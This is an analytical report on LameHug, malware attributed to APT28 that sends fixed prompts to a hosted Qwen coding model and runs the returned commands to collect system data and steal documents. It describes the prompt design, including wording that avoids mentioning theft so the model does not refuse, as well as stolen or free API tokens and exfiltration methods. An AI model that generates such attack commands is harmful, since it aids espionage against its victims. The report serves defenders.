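# LameHug: CERT-UA's report, the attribution to APT28 and how security firms judged it

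## What CERT-UA reported in July 2025

LameHug is a Windows program for stealing documents. Ukraine's national computer emergency team, CERT-UA, made it public on 17 July 2025, a week after learning of emails that carried the program to Ukrainian government offices. LameHug contains plain-language descriptions of what its commands should do. It sends these over the internet to a language model, an AI system that produces text or code in reply to written instructions, and runs whatever commands come back. Most programs of this type already contain the commands they will run on a victim's computer. CERT-UA linked the activity with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group tied to Russian military intelligence.

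Paganini's *LameHug* (2025), published one day after the disclosure, called LameHug the first known malware to generate attack commands with a language model. MITRE, an American non-profit, labels it similarly in *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in its public catalogue of hacking tools. Google, which calls the malware PROMPTSTEAL, was more careful. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described APT28's use of it as the first time Google had observed malware querying a language model in live operations. CERT-UA made no such claim, although Resilience Media's *Ukraine warns of AI-powered malware targeting the defence sector* (2025) says it did. CERT-UA's advisory, *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025), calls the model an "obvious feature" of the program and gives it a few sentences.

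### The model, the agency and the group

The model is Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which the Chinese company Alibaba built for programming tasks. Alibaba released its weights, the roughly 32 billion numbers the model learned in training, so anyone can download and run it. "Instruct" means this version was tuned to follow written instructions, called prompts. If someone types "list the files in this folder, newest first, with a Windows command", the model returns the command in a second or two. Programmers routinely use such models this way.

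LameHug sends requests to the model online through Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, instead of including its own copy, because a model of this size takes up tens of gigabytes and runs well only on powerful hardware. To use such a service, a program identifies its account with an API token, a secret string that works much like a password. Google's analysts think the tokens in LameHug were probably stolen, and Simonovich (2025), in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, an analysis for the security company Cato Networks, puts their number at about 270. The attackers therefore needed no AI system of their own, but their program needed an internet connection and a token that Hugging Face would still accept.

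CERT-UA is part of the State Service of Special Communications and Information Protection (SSSCIP). It receives reports of attacks on Ukrainian organisations, investigates them, and publishes advisories so that others can look for the same files and servers. SSSCIP's *Russian Cyber Operations* reports that CERT-UA and the service's monitoring centre handled 3,018 incidents in the first half of 2025, 17% more than in the previous six months.

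That review describes two developments that make LameHug look less surprising. Hackers had adopted a tactic that SSSCIP calls "Steal & Go", in which a program takes files and doesn't try to stay on the machine. (CERT-UA also mentions no function that would keep LameHug on a machine.) Some malware also already showed clear signs that an AI had written it. SSSCIP suspected that an AI had written the scripts in WRECKSTEEL, a file stealer it attributes to a different group. That AI would have written the scripts before the attack began, whereas LameHug queries a model during the attack.

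CERT-UA calls APT28 UAC-0001. Security companies each choose their own names for the groups they track, so APT28 is also known as Fancy Bear, Forest Blizzard, Sofacy, Pawn Storm and, at Google, FROZENLAKE. MITRE's *APT28* identifies the group with Unit 26165 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence directorate, and dates its activity to 2004 or earlier. Outside the security industry, the group is known mostly for the 2016 intrusions at Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign and the Democratic National Committee. In 2018 the United States indicted five of the unit's officers over other operations, including one against the World Anti-Doping Agency.

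"Moderate confidence" means that analysts consider a judgement credible and plausible but lack firm corroboration. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya pointed out in *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025) that CERT-UA published no reasons for its judgement.

### From the first emails to the advisory

On 10 July 2025 CERT-UA received word of emails circulating among "executive authorities", meaning bodies of Ukraine's executive branch. The sender posed as a representative of the relevant ministry and used a compromised email account. The operation also ran on compromised legitimate servers. CERT-UA named neither the ministry nor the recipients. The title of its advisory places the attack in the security and defence sector, as does the Ukrainian state's English summary of 28 July, SSSCIP's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025),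 which does not identify the offices involved.

Each email carried a ZIP archive with a Ukrainian name that translates as "Appendix.pdf.zip". The archive contained a file of the same name with the extension .pif, a file type from the days of DOS that Windows still runs as a program. The author wrote the program in Python and packed it with PyInstaller, a common tool that bundles a Python script with everything it needs to run on a computer without Python.

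The recipient had to open the archive and then the file inside it; CERT-UA describes no software flaw that would have let the attackers skip this step. According to Simonovich, the program displays a decoy PDF while it runs. *From Prompt to Payload*, a study of the samples by the security company Splunk, includes part of this PDF, with content aimed at a government agency or department.

CERT-UA published its advisory, numbered CERT-UA#16039, on 17 July. The trade press reported it within a day or so, but FDD's *Russian Cyber Threat Group Uses AI-Guided Malware* (2025), a brief from a Washington research institute, says the warning at first attracted little attention among Western analysts.

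LameHug was probably in use before the July emails. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in November 2025 that it had identified APT28 using the malware against Ukraine in June. Google did not give the exact date, the target or the delivery method, so its sighting cannot be matched to a particular email or file. Still, 10 July is best read as the day CERT-UA heard about the emails. Accounts that give it as the date of LameHug's discovery are correct only for its discovery by Ukraine.

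### What the program does, according to CERT-UA

According to CERT-UA, LameHug contains text that its author wrote in advance. It sends this text to the Qwen model through Hugging Face, receives commands, and runs them on the victim's computer. Some commands collect basic facts about the machine (its hardware, running processes, services and network connections) and save them in a text file. Others search the Documents, Downloads and Desktop folders, including subfolders, for Microsoft Office files, PDFs and plain text files, and copy them into a single folder.

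Then the program sends the folder's contents to the attackers. Some versions use SFTP, a standard way to transfer files over an encrypted connection, and others use HTTP POST, the kind of request a browser makes when someone submits a web form.

The word "statically" in the advisory means that the descriptions sent to the model are fixed, so infected computers in different ministries send the same ones. The model may word its commands slightly differently each time, but CERT-UA does not describe a program that sends its findings back to the model to get further commands.

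Several later summaries make LameHug sound much more capable than the program CERT-UA described. FDD wrote that the AI tells the malware how to "move through the network and disrupt, destroy, or steal information", and that the malware requested new actions based on its environment. Of these, CERT-UA reported only the theft of information, and FDD says later in the same brief that APT28 appears to have used the program for espionage. Splunk's introduction lists credential theft among LameHug's activities, but its code analysis shows only the collection of system details and documents.

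### Which files came by email

The advisory names three files. The first is the .pif file from the ZIP archive. The others are "AI_generator_uncensored_Canvas_PRO_v0.9.exe", which poses as an AI image generator, and a Python script called "image.py". CERT-UA wrote that it "additionally discovered" at least these two variants while investigating the incident, and that they differ in how they send data out. It did not say where it found them, and later accounts disagree about how the three files reached victims.

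The Hacker News, a trade news site, put all three files inside the emailed archive. Splunk cited CERT-UA for the statement that the malware arrived as an attachment disguised as an AI image generator, but the advisory contains no such statement. Another Splunk page, its *Analytics Story*, describes the delivery as ZIP archives containing .pif files. The image-generator account persists in MITRE's April 2026 entry, which describes LameHug as spreading through emails with "various AI-themed malicious attachments".

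The accounts closest to the advisory's wording support the narrower reading. SSSCIP's English summary mentions only the .pif file. According to the service's press statement, as reported in Odessa Journal's *New cyberattacks by Russian intelligence services on Ukrainian defense sector government agencies*, the further variants were found during the investigation. Zahorulko's *UAC-0001 (APT28) Attack Detection*, which paraphrases the advisory for the security company SOC Prime, gives the same account. Simonovich also places only the .pif file in the archive, and he lists a fourth file, a second image generator with a slightly higher version number.

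The .pif file came by email, but how the image generators reached their victims, if they had any, is unknown. Google Threat Intelligence Group says the program guides the user through making a picture while it fetches and runs its commands in the background, but does not say who received this version or how. It would be odd for a ministry official to send an "uncensored" picture generator as an appendix, so a separate route is plausible, such as a download page or a chat message, but nobody has documented one.

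If the image generators were distributed separately, the July emails were one of at least two campaigns, and the government offices that received them may not have been the only targets. If CERT-UA only found the files on a server the attackers were using, the files may never have reached anybody.

### Victims and damage

No published source gives a number of victims, successful infections or stolen files, including CERT-UA's advisory, SSSCIP's summary, Google's report and the security companies' analyses. Resilience Media noted in August 2025 that CERT-UA had not said whether the commands from the model ran successfully, which agencies the attackers had targeted, or whether they had reached any sensitive data. The Hacker News also wrote that the success of the approach was unknown. Odessa Journal, reporting on the press statement, wrote only that the group "attempted" to steal information.

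Google's later report lists LameHug as "observed in operations", while it calls two other AI-assisted programs in the same table experimental. This is good evidence that APT28 used LameHug against real targets, but not that the thefts succeeded. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* notes that Google did not confirm whether the command generation works reliably in practice.

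The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua attributes 110 recorded attacks on state bodies in the summer of 2025 to UAC-0001, in a passage that also discusses LameHug. The figure covers all of the group's activity in those months, and the site does not report how many of the attacks involved LameHug.

SSSCIP's *Cyber Threats*, the service's review of July to December 2025, would be the obvious place for a later count, but it never mentions LameHug. Its discussion of APT28 covers another operation, in which the hackers telephoned Ukrainian service members and defence workers before sending them a malicious spreadsheet. Over the half-year SSSCIP recorded 2,909 incidents, five rated "high" and none "critical", and it saw infections fall even as attackers sent out slightly more malware. These findings fit a small or failed campaign better than a great loss of documents. But CERT-UA placed the LameHug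 attack in the security and defence sector, and SSSCIP warns that its figures for that sector are incomplete because the armed forces' own cyber units handle many of the incidents there.

CERT-UA had a week to produce its advisory, which serves as a warning to other defenders. The advisory is strong evidence for what investigators could examine directly: an email, the account that sent it, a file, and the functions in the file's code. When CERT-UA writes that LameHug "provides for" the collection of documents, it is describing what the program can do. To establish whether the program took documents from a particular ministry computer, investigators would need records from that computer or from the server that would have received them. CERT-UA either lacked such records or did not publish them, and a government at war has good reason to withhold them.

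## What the captured samples showed

CERT-UA's advisory described LameHug in a few paragraphs. Two security companies later published detailed analyses of the files, Cato Networks (by Simonovich) on 23 July 2025 and Splunk in September. Both list the same four file fingerprints, short strings computed from a file's contents that in practice match only when the files are identical. Each analysis can therefore be used to check the other's account of the program, but both rely on the same four files: the emailed .pif file, two image generators and a bare Python script.

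Simonovich extracted the prompts from the files. PyInstaller packs a Python script without turning it into machine code, so an analyst can usually recover something close to the original code. The author had encoded prompts in Base64, a standard way to write any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. This hides the text from a casual search but is easy to reverse. The files do not contain the commands that an infected computer would run, but Splunk intercepted the model's replies and reconstructed the commands from them.

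Simonovich's list suggests that the four files contain only two programs. The script save_document.py became the .pif file, and image.py became the image generators.

### One run, step by step

When the victim opens the .pif version, it saves an embedded decoy PDF to the disk and opens it. Splunk found that the function that does this is named for opening a spreadsheet, perhaps a leftover from a version with a different decoy. The image generators need no decoy document because they do produce pictures, which they fetch from an image model on Hugging Face. Simonovich also found that the script contains a ready-made description of a naked woman, which he regards as part of the lure.

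The malware steals data in a background thread, which runs alongside the program's visible activity. In the .pif version, this thread starts before the PDF opens.

The thread sends the Qwen model two prompts. The first requests Windows commands that will create a specified folder, gather details of the computer and its network, and add them to a text file there. The second requests commands that will copy the user's Office, PDF and text files into the same folder. Both prompts include instructions to put everything on one line and return only commands, without formatting. Models like Qwen tend to surround their answers with explanations, which the Windows command shell would try to run as commands.

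Simonovich reprints one reply to the first prompt, which CERT-UA had documented. The reply contains twenty queries. Twelve concern the computer and its user, such as the processor, running programs, network settings and the user's group memberships. The other eight concern Active Directory, Microsoft's system for keeping track of the people, computers and groups in an organisation's network. These queries go somewhat beyond the "basic" information about the machine that CERT-UA described, since full results would give the attackers an outline of the whole office network. The replies Splunk intercepted use the same administrative tools, and a standard Windows tool to copy the documents.

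LameHug then runs whatever reply it receives. Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that the program "blindly executed" the output, and neither Simonovich nor Splunk describes any step that checks a reply before running it. A bad reply could therefore ruin a run without the program detecting the error. Even the documented reply could partly fail in this way. It joins its queries so that each runs only if the previous one succeeded, and it ends with eight Active Directory queries that need a tool Windows does not normally install on office computers. On a machine without that tool, the first of the eight would fail and the other seven would not run.

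The last step is the upload, which the author wrote as ordinary Python code that doesn't use the model. The image generators send the folder's contents by SFTP, using a login stored in the program, and the .pif version uploads them to a web address. Both prompts name the folder because the upload code has to know where to find the files.

### The same two prompts on every computer

The prompts in the files are fixed, as CERT-UA had said. Neither contains a user name, Windows version or list of installed programs, and the second includes nothing collected through the first. The malware sends the information it collects to the attackers' server, never to the model.

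This limits what the model can contribute. Its replies vary because language models usually generate text with some randomness, so one run may use a different tool or order from the next. The second prompt also doesn't specify which file types count as Office documents, so one run might collect spreadsheets and another miss them. But none of these differences depend on the victim, so a computer full of military plans would get the same range of replies as an empty one.

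The documented reply contains placeholders for the names of the user and the computer. Windows fills these in when the command runs, as it would in any prewritten script, and the model never receives the names.

Süleyman Özarslan, co-founder of Picus Security, read the source code and reached the same conclusion. *APT28's Toolkit* (Underhill, 2025) quotes him as calling the design "hardcoding with extra steps". Hardcoding means writing the commands into the program beforehand.

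To adapt to its target, a program would have to send the model information about that target. PromptLock, an academic project that outsiders at first mistook for real ransomware, did this. According to Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI*, it used a language model to interpret the files on a computer, make decisions based on them, and write a ransom note suited to the victim. LameHug's author could have added a similar loop by putting the results of the first prompt into the second, but the four files contain no sign of one.

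Wiz also reports that the generated code varied with each execution and seems to have failed in a number of cases, but it is describing several incidents together, so this is weak evidence about LameHug. Wiz differs slightly from Simonovich on the encoding of the prompts. Simonovich presents it as a way to hide the program's purpose, while Wiz says that the program sends the prompts to the model still encoded and the model interprets them. Splunk's description of the .pif version fits Wiz's account. If Wiz is right, the model has to decode each request before answering it and could make mistakes in doing so.

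### Claims that LameHug adapts

Splunk's code analysis does not confirm the credential theft mentioned in its introduction, and MITRE, whose catalogue entry cites Splunk, does not include it among the more than twenty techniques it lists for LameHug. A password saved in a Word file would still be sent out with the other documents. Splunk also says in the introduction that LameHug adapts its behaviour to evade detection. The program does not detect defences and respond to them, though the changing wording of its commands might get past a defence that looks for one exact line of text.

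Splunk also writes that the commands run with administrator-level privileges, but neither Splunk nor MITRE describes how LameHug would obtain them. A program normally runs with the rights of the user who opens it, which are enough to copy that user's own documents.

Logpoint (2025), a Danish security company, went further in a press release, saying that LameHug prompts the model to "assess the victim's network" and then to construct attack strategies that increase the damage. Its chief technology officer, Christian Have, added that the program asks how to attack most efficiently "based on the victims' systems". The samples contradict both statements. The first prompt mentions network information only to request commands for collecting it. Any assessment would be made later by whoever opened the text file on the attackers' server. Khadgi's *LAMEHUG* (2025), an advisory that the company Guardsix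 dated one day before the press release, describes the same fixed sequence as Simonovich, in which the program gathers system details, copies documents and sends them out. The advisory may well be the technical assessment that Logpoint was advertising, since the subject and timing match, though Guardsix does not say so on its page.

Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* gives another account, in which the malware lets hackers "interact with it using prompts", much as they would query a language model, and is designed to move around a system. Neither Simonovich nor Splunk describes any channel through which an operator could send LameHug a new instruction. The mistake probably comes from Google's report, which Axios was covering. Google wrote that the image generator "guides the user through a series of prompts", but the user there is the victim, and the prompts are for pictures.

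Axios also said, wrongly, that LameHug can obscure its own code to avoid detection. The mistake is easy to make because Google's summary describes LameHug and another program, PROMPTFLUX, in a single sentence. PROMPTFLUX, which is experimental, uses Google's Gemini model to rewrite its own source code. Google's detailed description of LameHug mentions only that it generates commands.

All these claims start from the fact that LameHug's commands do not exist until the model generates them, which can fairly be called "dynamic". They are wrong if they mean that the commands are also generated in response to the victim. That would be a much greater achievement, and much more worrying.

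### Where the API tokens came from

Simonovich's figure of about 270 tokens is the only count specific to LameHug among these analyses, and The Hacker News repeats it from him.

Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro of SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, reported a much larger figure in their 2025 conference talk, *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*. They searched a year of uploads to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files, for programs containing API keys for AI services, and found more than 6,000 unique keys in over 7,000 files. Paganini (2025), in *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*, notes that most of these files were harmless software whose developers had left keys in by mistake. The figure therefore shows how common this mistake is, not how many tokens LameHug used or where its author got them.

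Fishbein (2026), in *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, an article for the security company Intezer, doubts that the files contain tokens at all. She writes that no embedded key has been observed and that LameHug might instead register for a token while it runs. Her evidence is that Splunk reported no embedded key, but Splunk's study does not discuss how the program identifies itself to Hugging Face, so this is weak evidence against Simonovich's number. Registration would also require the program to open an account from the victim's computer with an email address, and nobody who examined the files describes this. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro, who name LameHug as a leading example of malware built around a language model, say that such programs generally contain their keys and prompts. The files probably contained about 270 tokens.

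It is harder to establish who owned them. Google judged that they were probably stolen but gave no reasons. Fishbein points out that Hugging Face gives out free accounts without asking for a payment card, so an attacker could have opened a few hundred. Either method would cost little money. Google's judgement deserves some weight because its analysts follow APT28 closely, but they have not said that they saw Hugging Face's account records.

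The number of tokens, 270, is oddly high. According to Fishbein, a free token allows a few hundred requests an hour. A run of LameHug needs two, not counting any for pictures, so a single token could serve a hundred or more infected computers every hour, and 270 could serve tens of thousands. The July emails went to Ukrainian government offices, and there is no evidence of an operation of that size.

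The extra tokens make more sense as backups. Paganini observes that malware of this type stops working if somebody revokes its keys, and Cyber Security News describes multiple keys in one file as a redundancy tactic. An owner may notice strange activity and cancel a token, or Hugging Face may block an account. With 270 tokens, the program could keep working after losing many of them, provided it switches to another when one fails. Spreading the requests over many accounts would also make each account look less busy.

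This insurance has a gap, because anyone who captures the file gets every token in it. Fishbein tested 647 keys that she and a colleague had pulled from files on VirusTotal, about a ninth of them for Hugging Face, and about 99.5% no longer worked. She suspects that AI companies search VirusTotal for their own keys and cancel the ones they find. If so, all of LameHug's tokens probably stopped working soon after someone uploaded a copy.

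### Google's note on later samples

In November 2025 Google reported "continued development" of the malware. In new samples, parts of the program were obfuscated, or scrambled to make them harder to read, and the program contacted its server differently. If these samples came after CERT-UA's disclosure in July, someone was still improving LameHug despite the exposure.

However, Google's one-sentence note does not date the new samples, and it also fits files that were already public. Splunk found that one version encodes its prompts and sends stolen data by web upload, while another uses SFTP. Google first saw the malware in June and describes it as an image generator, which matches the SFTP version. The "new" samples could then be the .pif file from the July emails, or close relatives of it. They could equally be something no other company has described, and the account above may then be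 out of date in places. Google does not say whether the prompts changed. A version that sent the model information about the victim would overturn the main finding of the file analysis.

### Intent, authorship and success

The code is simple, doesn't hide its use of an AI service and exists in several variants. Simonovich infers from this that APT28 was testing an idea. He may be right, but the files are only indirect evidence of intent, and an author in a hurry could have produced the same ones for a serious operation.

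The files contain even less evidence of who that author was. Neither Simonovich nor Splunk published any feature of the code that points to a particular group. Simonovich takes the link to APT28 from CERT-UA, and Splunk's study names no group. The decoy PDF, with content meant for a government department, is evidence of the intended reader but does little to identify the attacker, because many people might want to spy on a Ukrainian ministry.

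The replies Splunk intercepted show that the model would answer the prompts with plausible commands. It was unlikely to refuse, since neither prompt mentions theft and a technician taking inventory of an office's computers might type something similar. The replies cannot show whether the same exchange ever took place on a ministry computer.

Hugging Face may hold some of the missing evidence. Wiz notes that requests to an AI service probably leave logs that the provider can examine. Because LameHug sends the same two prompts from every computer, searching the logs for that text could give a rough count of its runs, excluding those by analysts. The accounts behind the tokens would show whether the attackers stole the tokens or signed up for them. None of the companies that examined LameHug cites such records.

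## How strong the link to APT28 is

Analysts have published nothing from LameHug's code that identifies its author, so the link to APT28 depends on evidence that CERT-UA and Google have not published. Outsiders can still work out which organisations attributed it to APT28 independently, and whether LameHug fits the group's usual activity.

### How analysts attribute an attack

Lee, Rascagneres and Ventura, researchers at Cisco's Talos security group, describe the evidence private companies usually use to identify attackers. The attackers may have reused a server or code from an earlier operation, or worked in a way that analysts recognise. The choice of targets is also evidence, since spies tend to pursue the same kinds of people for years. Governments can add intelligence that companies cannot collect. Dutch intelligence, for example, reportedly broke into a security camera in the building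 used by APT29, another Russian group.

Technical clues can mislead, as the Talos researchers found with WellMess, a program that British, American and Canadian agencies attribute to APT29. One sample's server address led them, through two more steps, to a web domain that Microsoft had tied to APT28. Another sample's file name led to DarkHotel, a group from a different country. They considered both links weak. Shared code can also mislead. In another case, a researcher found the same distinctive fragment in two malicious programs, and someone on Twitter recognised it as part of a common encryption library.

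The public clues from LameHug's infrastructure are weak. The attackers used other people's servers and somebody else's email account, so ownership records lead to more victims. Simonovich reports that the emails were sent through a commercial VPN, a service that relays traffic for many unrelated customers. APT28 uses VPNs and stolen mailboxes, but so do many other attackers. In 2020 Trend Micro described APT28 using a VPN and a hacked cloud server to reach the mailbox of a chicken farm in Oman, from which it sent phishing emails around the world.

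The targets fit APT28, but they would also fit several other groups. A Ukrainian ministry is a natural target for any Russian service, and SSSCIP attributes WRECKSTEEL, the file stealer with apparently AI-written scripts, to a different group. If the attribution is wrong, the most likely mistake is confusing one Russian group with another.

APT28's earlier use of language models also slightly supports the attribution. MITRE, citing reports that Microsoft and OpenAI published in February 2024, records that the group had used them to help with scripts and to research satellites. APT28 was therefore experimenting with the technology more than a year before LameHug appeared, but many others were too.

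### What "moderate confidence" means

CERT-UA's advisory does not define the term. Many security companies adapt a scale from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language* sets out one version.

A moderate-confidence judgement on that scale lacks firm corroboration. It may rest partly on assumptions, and some information may conflict with it. High confidence requires consistent, good-quality reporting from several sources, few gaps and a low risk of deception. Sophos warns that even a high-confidence judgement may be wrong. Low confidence is for evidence that is fragmentary, old or of doubtful origin.

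The grades describe the evidence and don't translate into odds. If CERT-UA uses the term in the usual way, it had some credible reason beyond the choice of target to name APT28, but could not exclude other explanations. An analyst might use the term for a single good source or for several indifferent ones, so it matters that the rationale is missing, as Mishcon de Reya pointed out.

Bias doesn't explain much about CERT-UA's attribution, though Ukraine's war with Russia could make the agency too ready to blame Russia. An agency looking for propaganda would be unlikely to call its confidence "moderate", and it would gain little by naming one Russian unit instead of another.

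CERT-UA's hedge was easy to miss from the start, because the advisory's title names UAC-0001 without qualification and only the body gives the confidence level. SSSCIP kept the confidence level in its English summary and added that Russian special services control the group.

### Who made the judgement and who repeated it

Several well-known organisations now link LameHug to APT28, which makes the attribution look better corroborated than it is. Simonovich took the link from CERT-UA and at first kept its hedge, but his conclusion drops the hedge and calls the campaign "APT28's attempt at learning how to weaponize LLMs".

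MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue is a standard reference for defenders, so its April 2026 entry will probably settle the question for many readers. MITRE writes that "LAMEHUG has been attributed to APT28", cites three sources, and gives no level of confidence. The data file that accompanies the entry, MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG (S9035)*, identifies the sources as Splunk, Google and Cato. Splunk names no group and Cato relied on CERT-UA, so Google is the only one of the three that could have reached the judgement independently. MITRE does not cite CERT-UA's advisory. It cites only Google and Cato for its narrower statement that APT28 used the program against targets in Ukraine.

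Two MITRE engineers, Marissa Dotter and Gianpaolo Russo, had already treated LameHug as APT28's work in August 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE*, Russo relied on CERT-UA's report, which came out while the two were preparing a conference talk. They added no evidence about the attacker.

In February 2026, CrowdStrike's annual threat report listed APT28's deployment of LameHug among its findings (CrowdStrike, 2026). CrowdStrike may well have evidence of its own, since it has followed the group for a decade and investigated its intrusion at the Democratic National Committee. But the finding is a single sentence that gives no evidence, so it is unclear whether CrowdStrike reached this conclusion independently or accepted what CERT-UA and Google had said.

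None of these organisations disputes the link, but that only mildly supports it, because those without access to the attackers' servers or the victims' computers have little evidence to test it against.

### How far Google's statement helps

Google Threat Intelligence Group said that APT28 was using the malware in June, but it gave no confidence level and did not publish the basis for the attribution.

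Google probably reached this view by itself. It saw the malware before the emails that CERT-UA heard about on 10 July were sent, and it has its own name for it. In the same report, Google describes PROMPTFLUX, the program that rewrites its own code, as "unattributed to a specific threat actor", so it apparently had evidence about who was behind LameHug that it lacked for PROMPTFLUX.

Google and CERT-UA may have started from different files. Google describes an image generator, while the July emails carried the .pif version with its decoy document. Yet the instructions that Google prints match those that Simonovich extracted from the .pif file word for word, including the odd phrase "networks information". Nobody had published LameHug before 17 July, so whoever sent the emails very probably got the program from the same source as the people Google saw in June. If Google correctly identified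 those people, its finding supports CERT-UA's attribution of the emails.

Google's attribution is weaker evidence because Google published it almost four months after CERT-UA's report and refers to that report. Its sentence could mean that analysts recognised APT28 in June, or that they attributed the June activity later, when they already had CERT-UA's advisory. Google certainly made the attribution before CERT-UA only if the first reading is right.

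CERT-UA and Google could also have shared intelligence. Security companies do pass information to CERT-UA. Zahorulko's *UAC-0001 (APT28) Activity Detection* reports that in another APT28 case, the security company ESET told the agency in May 2025 about unauthorised access to a Ukrainian government email account. CERT-UA has not said who told it about the LameHug emails, and neither its advisory nor Google's report mentions an exchange between them. If one gave the other the crucial evidence, their attributions are not independent. A second team of specialists would still have examined the evidence and agreed, which would lend the attribution some support, though much less than a separate discovery.

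Google's statement therefore makes it probable that APT28 used LameHug, and justifies more confidence in this than CERT-UA's advisory alone. The public evidence still does not justify high confidence, which would require corroboration that outsiders could recognise as independent.

### Simple code from a capable group

Simonovich inferred that APT28 was running a trial partly because LameHug lacks "the sophisticated evasion techniques typically associated with APT28 operations". This inference assumes that APT28 wrote LameHug. If someone else did, the lack of those techniques doesn't need a trial to explain it. A sceptic could conclude from the same observation that APT28 probably didn't write the program.

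The best evidence against the link is the other malware APT28 was using at the time. CERT-UA's *Cyberattacks UAC-0001 (APT28) in relation to public authorities using BEARDSHELL and COVENANT* (2025) came out on 21 June, the same month as Google's sighting of LameHug. It covers BEARDSHELL, which lets its operators run commands on a victim's computer, and is also catalogued under SLIMAGENT, which records keystrokes and takes screenshots. ESET, which calls the group Sednit, examined both programs in March 2026. BEARDSHELL receives its orders through a commercial cloud storage service that has no public documentation for programmers, so its developers had to imitate the service's own software. When a change to the service breaks BEARDSHELL, they release a fix within hours. Developers this capable seem unlikely to have written LameHug, which runs its language model's replies without checking them.

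But they may not be the same people. ESET also reports that the group's advanced tools largely disappeared from view in 2019, and that the malware in its phishing attacks since then "consisted mostly of simple script-based implants". LameHug is a simple script that arrived in a phishing email, so it is fairer to compare it with the group's other phishing tools, several of which are crude.

Trend Micro described an APT28 program from 2020 that received commands through a Google Drive account. The program was used to spy on foreign ministries, but early versions did not handle international keyboards properly, which made it difficult to list files with foreign characters in their names. The author fixed this and later added encryption that could have been there from the beginning. Trend Micro thought the improvements looked like a beginner's. The program also contained the login for its Google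 Drive account, much as LameHug contains its Hugging Face tokens. Trend Micro wrote that attribution would have been difficult from the samples alone, and that a defender would not normally suspect a state group. The company was confident in its attribution because it had been monitoring APT28's activities for years.

HOOKEDGE, a more recent example, is a batch script, which is a plain text file of Windows commands. Recorded Future's *BlueDelta Targets Defense and Diplomacy with HOOKEDGE*, from August 2026, describes how it reached victims through Word documents with macros. The attackers used it against organisations in Romania, Spain and Türkiye from September 2025, about two months after the LameHug emails. The malware communicates by opening the Edge browser out of sight and visiting a free website meant for testing web software. The free service allows only 100 requests per address,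 and Recorded Future thinks this limit shaped how often the malware checks in.

CybelAngel's *APT28 Explained* notes that published reports cover only detected operations, so they may leave out the group's best tools. That makes it harder to judge APT28's skill, but it matters less for attributing LameHug, which is itself a detected phishing tool. APT28's known phishing tools are a reasonable guide to what another from the group would look like.

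The simplicity of the code is therefore very weak evidence of who wrote it. APT28 often uses simple phishing malware, but so do most other attackers. Russo told Infosecurity Magazine that his team at MITRE had built a nearly identical prototype in its own laboratory, so the design doesn't help identify the author either.

Unlike these other tools, LameHug has no published link to the group's older code. ESET traced SLIMAGENT through samples from 2018 back to Xagent, the group's main spying program in the 2010s. Both programs colour their logs the same way, with program names in blue, keystrokes in red and window titles in green. BEARDSHELL and another of the group's old tools share an unusual equation, which is part of a block of code that serves only to confuse analysts. ESET considered whether someone had planted the equation to frame APT28, but decided that a forger would probably have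 copied it exactly. It attributed SLIMAGENT and BEARDSHELL to the group with high confidence.

Recorded Future had less evidence linking HOOKEDGE to APT28 and made the link with only moderate confidence. It found code shared with HEADLACE, an earlier APT28 program, including identical variable names, as well as infrastructure and targets familiar from APT28's earlier activity. CERT-UA expressed the same level of confidence about LameHug, but readers can check and dispute Recorded Future's reasons.

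### What would raise or lower confidence

The most useful addition would be an explanation from CERT-UA or Google of why they link LameHug to APT28, which needn't reveal a secret source. A statement that one of LameHug's servers was also used in a known APT28 operation in the same weeks would help a great deal. So would finding BEARDSHELL or another of the group's own tools on a computer that LameHug had infected. Distinctive code shared with APT28's known tools would help too, but LameHug is short and relies on standard components, so there may be none to find. Legal action sometimes settles such questions years later, as when the American indictment of 2018 accused named officers of Unit 26165 of developing Xagent.

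Confidence in the attribution should fall if evidence emerges that another group had LameHug before 17 July 2025, or that its servers were part of another group's operation at the time. It should also fall somewhat if Google discloses that it took the attribution from CERT-UA. The attackers may have deliberately tried to implicate APT28, but there is little evidence of this. The attackers behind Olympic Destroyer, which disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics, planted many clues in their program that pointed to other groups. Nobody has published a clue in LameHug's files that points to APT28, so any false clues would have to be in the evidence that CERT-UA and Google have withheld.

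Samples from after CERT-UA's advisory are weaker evidence for or against the link to APT28. Simonovich published the program's instructions to the model within a week of the advisory, and anyone could have built a copy since then.

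## How much the language model mattered in practice

Specialists disagree about how much it matters that LameHug requests its commands from a language model, mainly because some are judging LameHug itself and others are judging the malware they expect to follow it. Several call the program simple or crude.

### The judgements

Simonovich considers LameHug a proof of concept that also signals "the beginning of a new era". He calls it a test because the code is basic, the use of AI is undisguised, the prompts and services are easy to identify, there are several variants, and Russia has long tried out cyber weapons in Ukraine. The undisguised AI and the identifiable prompts are nearly the same observation. The choice of Ukraine as a target is weak evidence of a test, since Russia also badly wants to spy on Ukraine. None of these reasons supports his forecast of a "new era".

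Splunk calls LameHug a "new step in malware development" towards attacks that adapt in real time and are therefore harder to predict. This is the least convincing of the favourable judgements, because LameHug sends the same two prompts from every computer.

LameHug was the first malware that Google Threat Intelligence Group had seen query a language model in a live operation. The group described a "new operational phase of AI abuse" but called the technique "still nascent". Billy Leonard, a technical lead in the group, told Axios that "this isn't 'the sky is falling, end of the world'".

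MITRE's Gianpaolo Russo described the operation to Infosecurity Magazine as "fairly primitive". He saw no "intelligent control" in it, since people had scripted the sequence of steps and the model handled only low-level tasks. His team had already built something nearly identical. Russo still thought LameHug was important as a pilot. He expected attackers to soon let models make more of the decisions, so that one person could supervise attacks on many targets at once.

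The harshest judgements come from Wiz and Picus Security. Wiz compared LameHug with three other cases of malicious code that used AI, and concluded that the attackers would have done better without AI. Süleyman Özarslan of Picus called the design "hardcoding with extra steps" and told Underhill that it was "arguably the most inefficient malware design I've seen in years". But Wiz also thinks such programs look like a first step towards malware that uses AI to spread or adapt.

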